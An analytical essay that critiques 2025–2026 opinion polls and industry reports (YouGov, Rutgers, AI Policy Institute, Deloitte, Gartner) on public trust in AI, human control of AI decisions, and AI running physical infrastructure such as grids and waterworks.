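If people feared machines more than chatbots, they should rate AI lower on physical tasks than on language tasks. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 US adult citizens from 31 March to 2 April 2026 and asked how capable AI is now at 22 tasks "compared to people who do these things professionally". The table combines the "much" and "somewhat" responses for six of these tasks.

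| Task | AI is better | About equal | AI is worse | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 47% | 20% | 19% | 14% |
| Writing news articles | 20% | 22% | 42% | 16% |
| Providing customer service | 18% | 20% | 48% | 13% |
| Performing surgery | 14% | 13% | 48% | 24% |
| Driving cars | 14% | 16% | 54% | 16% |
| Judging court cases | 10% | 10% | 57% | 23% |

People rate AI far lower at driving than at translation, but they rate it about as low at judging court cases, which doesn't involve operating a machine. Customer service, the work chatbots are best known for, scores about the same as surgery. People therefore don't seem to be put off by AI having a body. They may care more about what happens to someone when it makes a mistake. Each person rated a random 15 of the 22 tasks, giving roughly 750 answers per task, so differences of a few points mean little.

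The answers on driving also look more pessimistic than the record of Waymo's cars, which crash much less often than human drivers in the same areas. The two are not directly comparable, because YouGov asked about professional drivers and about AI in general, including systems much worse than Waymo's. When YouGov asked about a decade from now, 41% expected AI to drive worse than professionals.

Opinion is moving in the same direction elsewhere. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of Americans who think AI drives worse than people fell by seven points between 2023 and 2026, slightly more than the fall for financial or medical advice. Most of those who changed their minds did not come to think AI was better. More people came to rate AI above humans on only one task, helping students with homework, a typical chatbot task, where the share rose only from 26% to 29%. Americans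 did not become more positive about AI in general over the same period, and the share who think it does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026.

Riding in a driverless car takes more trust than rating its driving well. In a separate YouGov poll, 29% said they would feel safe as a passenger in a driverless car, compared with 81% in a car driven by a person. The gap was smaller for pedestrians: 27% would feel safe walking in a city with driverless cars, and 65% in a city without them. In a US survey by Public First (2025), majorities in most demographic groups thought they were unlikely to ride in a self-driving car.

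Pedestrians' views on self-driving cars are a better guide than passengers' views to what people think of AI that controls infrastructure. A nervous passenger can take another taxi, but a pedestrian can't choose who drives the cars on the street, just as a household can't choose who controls its water.

General questions about AI are even harder to use. The ONS, Britain's statistics office, shows respondents a definition that includes ChatGPT, face recognition and self-driving vehicles before asking what they think of AI. One person may answer with a chatbot in mind, and another may be thinking of a self-driving car.

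### Letting AI help, and letting it decide

Polls show more clearly how much authority people would give AI. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports an online survey of 5,154 US adults between 5 July and 1 August 2026. For hiring, 34% would let AI assist but not make the final decision, and fewer than 10% would let it make that decision without human supervision. Results were similar for loans, college admission, parole and priority for medical procedures, and 45% to 54% wanted no AI at all in these decisions. Yet 72% of respondents had used a major AI tool.

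In December 2025, 68% of Americans told YouGov they would not let AI act for them without specific approval. In *One in five American adults under 30 say they have had an ongoing personal friendship with an AI chatbot* (2026), YouGov asked which tasks people would let AI do without human oversight. The most popular were negotiating the price of a major purchase and answering phone calls and messages, at 28% each. Among people who use AI at least daily, 52% would let it negotiate, compared with 8% of those who never use it. This may be because using AI makes people trust it more, or because people who already trust it are more likely to use it.

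Some people already delegate more to AI than these answers imply. EY (2026), a survey by a consultancy that sells AI services, found that 16% of people in the countries it covered had used AI that acted for them without human intervention in the past six months. Its examples include refilling a shopping cart and managing money. An unwanted purchase is easy to return, so this is weak evidence about whether people would accept AI that controls water pumps.

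Morning Consult polled 1,976 US adults on 25 February 2026 for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank. Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026) reports that 79% said a human being should always make the final decision before lethal force is used, and 75% said AI was not yet reliable enough for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight. In ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), 49% supported researching AI-controlled weapons but not deploying them, and 21% favoured deployment.

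A better model might win over people who think AI is not yet reliable, but it will not win over those who think a person should always decide. The two majorities are so large that many people must hold both views. Whether people object on principle or because of reliability also matters for a power grid, but nobody can infer the answer from a poll about weapons.

These results probably show that people distinguish between AI that helps and AI that decides, since the pattern appears in several polls by different organisations. But they don't necessarily show what people think about AI in infrastructure. Hiring and parole are judgements about a particular person, who may want a human to hear their side, and that concern doesn't arise when AI controls a pump. A firing decision can also wait for human approval, whereas some protective actions on a grid can't, and none of the poll questions mentioned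 a case in which waiting would cause the harm.

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) comes closer to plant engineering. In its survey of 1,007 likely US voters on 10 and 11 June 2026, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 6% disagreed. Respondents only had to agree or disagree with the statement, and it is hard to think of a reason to disagree. The statement included no drawbacks, such as what happens to a tank in a storm when somebody switches off the software running its pumps. It also covered only the most powerful systems, which may not include the modest agent that a water company might install.

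### How the alternative changes the answer

The same survey illustrates how much the wording matters. The AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between banning data centres in their area and allowing them. It described allowing them in two different ways but kept the wording of the ban the same.

| Alternative to the ban | Chose the ban | Chose the alternative | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres with no AI-specific rules | 57% | 21% | 22% |
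| Data centres with AI guardrails | 38% | 47% | 15% |

When asked about data centres, 57% of voters would ban them, but only 38% would if the alternative was to allow them with guardrails. Opponents and supporters could therefore each cite an accurate figure that favours their side. Voters' answers may be consistent, since someone who prefers a regulated data centre to none, and none to an unregulated one, would choose the ban in the first question and reject it in the second. Part of the shift may have little to do with safety, because the guardrails included job protections such as retraining for workers.

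A poll question about AI in a waterworks would have the same problem. If people had to choose between keeping AI away from the pumps and letting it run them, many would probably keep it away. Some might change their answer if the second option included an operator who could take over and a float switch that the AI couldn't override. Both results would be accurate for the question asked, but water companies would want to publish the second and their critics the first.

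Wording can also tilt answers about regulation. The AI Policy Institute asked people to choose between mandatory standards and no regulation. The standards covered bioweapons and AI that escapes human control, while the other option placed all responsibility for illegal activity on users. Respondents preferred the standards by 78% to 8%. On a plainer question, 59% supported national-security testing by the federal government. YouGov's poll in the spring found 75% wanting AI to be more regulated, so the broad preference for regulation is not the product of one pollster's phrasing, although the size of the majority and the rules it wants depend a good deal on how the question is worded.

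### What Deloitte's 58% counts

Executives sound much readier than the public. Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) surveyed 3,235 business and IT leaders in 24 countries in August and September 2025. It reports that 58% of companies already use physical AI and that 80% expect to within two years.

Deloitte's definition of physical AI is close to that of embodied AI. A system has to perceive its surroundings and make decisions, but it can act through a plant's controls as well as through a robot. However, Deloitte asked how far the organisation was "currently utilizing physical AI (e.g., robotics, automated machinery)" in its operations. A manager whose factory has a welding arm from 2005 that repeats one programmed movement and perceives nothing could reasonably say yes. Elsewhere in the survey, Deloitte counts smart monitoring and digital twins (computer models of real equipment)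 as physical AI, though neither necessarily moves anything. When leaders chose the type that would have the greatest impact on their industry, 40% picked one of these two, and 20% picked robots that work alongside people.

The 58% also includes any use at all, however slight. Only 18% reported moderate or greater use. (Deloitte's text presents this as 18% of the users, which would be about 10% of everyone surveyed, but its regional figures of 17% to 20% suggest that it means 18% of everyone.)

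Because of this low threshold, the headline figure for physical AI is not directly comparable with Deloitte's 23% for AI agents, which counts only moderate or greater use. By that standard, physical AI is slightly less common than agents, although the two figures make it look more than twice as common.

The sample raises the figure further, because every organisation in the survey already had at least one AI system in daily use and every respondent had some responsibility for AI. The 58% therefore applies only to companies that use AI. If, for illustration, half of all companies were like those surveyed and none of the rest used physical AI, the share among all companies would be 29%.

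The 80% figure is an expectation, and these leaders seem optimistic. A quarter of them said their organisation had put at least 40% of its AI experiments into production, and 54% expected to reach that level within three to six months. Deloitte expects physical AI to spread more slowly than agents, because the equipment is expensive and safety rules are stricter.

Deloitte sells advice on adopting AI, and a client who reads that most competitors already have it may want it too. That is no reason to think Deloitte invented anything, but it could choose which number to put in the headline. It published the question, the sample and the definition, so readers can see the problems.

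Deloitte's survey lacks the information that would be most useful for infrastructure. Deloitte groups energy companies with resources and industrial firms, and its published figures on physical AI do not separate utilities. The figures also don't distinguish a drone that photographs power lines from an agent that can disconnect one. The survey also doesn't measure how worried executives are about accidents. Deloitte asked which AI risks most concerned their organisations, and 73% chose data privacy or security, but the risks it lists do not include physical injury or damage.

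### Gartner's forecast of a national shutdown

On 12 February 2026, the research and advisory company Gartner (2026) predicted that misconfigured AI will shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. The forecast concerns cyber-physical systems, a term Gartner uses for operational technology, robots, drones and other computing that interacts with the physical world.

Gartner argues that an ordinary mistake, such as a flawed update script or a misplaced decimal, may cause a failure, rather than an attack or a natural disaster. Modern models are so complex that even their developers can't always predict what a small configuration change will do. In Gartner's example, a predictive model on a power grid misclassifies a pattern of demand as instability, then needlessly cuts off customers or isolates part of the grid.

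Each step in Gartner's example is possible. But Gartner supports the example by stating that modern power networks rely on AI to balance generation and consumption in real time. In Europe, at least, local devices with fixed settings and conventional control software do most of the balancing, while AI mainly produces forecasts. A bad forecast can still lead operators to make a bad decision, but that is a different failure from the one Gartner describes, and people have a chance to notice it.

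Gartner's press release explains how such a failure could happen, but it gives no probability, data or method for the forecast and refers clients to a longer report. It also doesn't define a shutdown. The forecast could easily come true if one town's water plant stopping for an afternoon counts, but it is a much bolder claim if the whole country has to lose power.

The G20 includes 19 countries, along with the European Union and the African Union, so the three years from 2026 to the end of 2028 give 57 country-years. If "will" in Gartner's forecast means a 90% chance, and every country has the same independent chance *p* of such a shutdown each year, then 1 − (1 − *p*)^57 = 0.9, which makes *p* about 4%. At that rate, the 19 countries together would have, on average, about three such shutdowns every four years. The best-known incidents so far include none, so Gartner must expect the danger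 to grow quickly or be using a broad definition. It might be right to expect growth, because companies are still connecting AI to equipment, but it would need to say how fast.

Even after a real shutdown, it might not be clear straight away whether AI was the cause. People briefly suspected AI of causing the US ground stop in November 2026, but the apparent cause was a badly installed router. The incident supports Gartner's warning about ordinary mistakes by well-meaning staff, though it also shows that such mistakes can happen without AI.

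Gartner also has something to sell. The release advertises its research and a series of security conferences, and a dramatic forecast with a date attracts more attention than advice to check configurations. The advice is mostly sound. Gartner recommends testing changes on a detailed simulation of the plant, monitoring them once they are live, being able to reverse them, and giving authorised operators an override. A water company could follow all of this without believing the forecast, and would have good reason to even if it used no AI.
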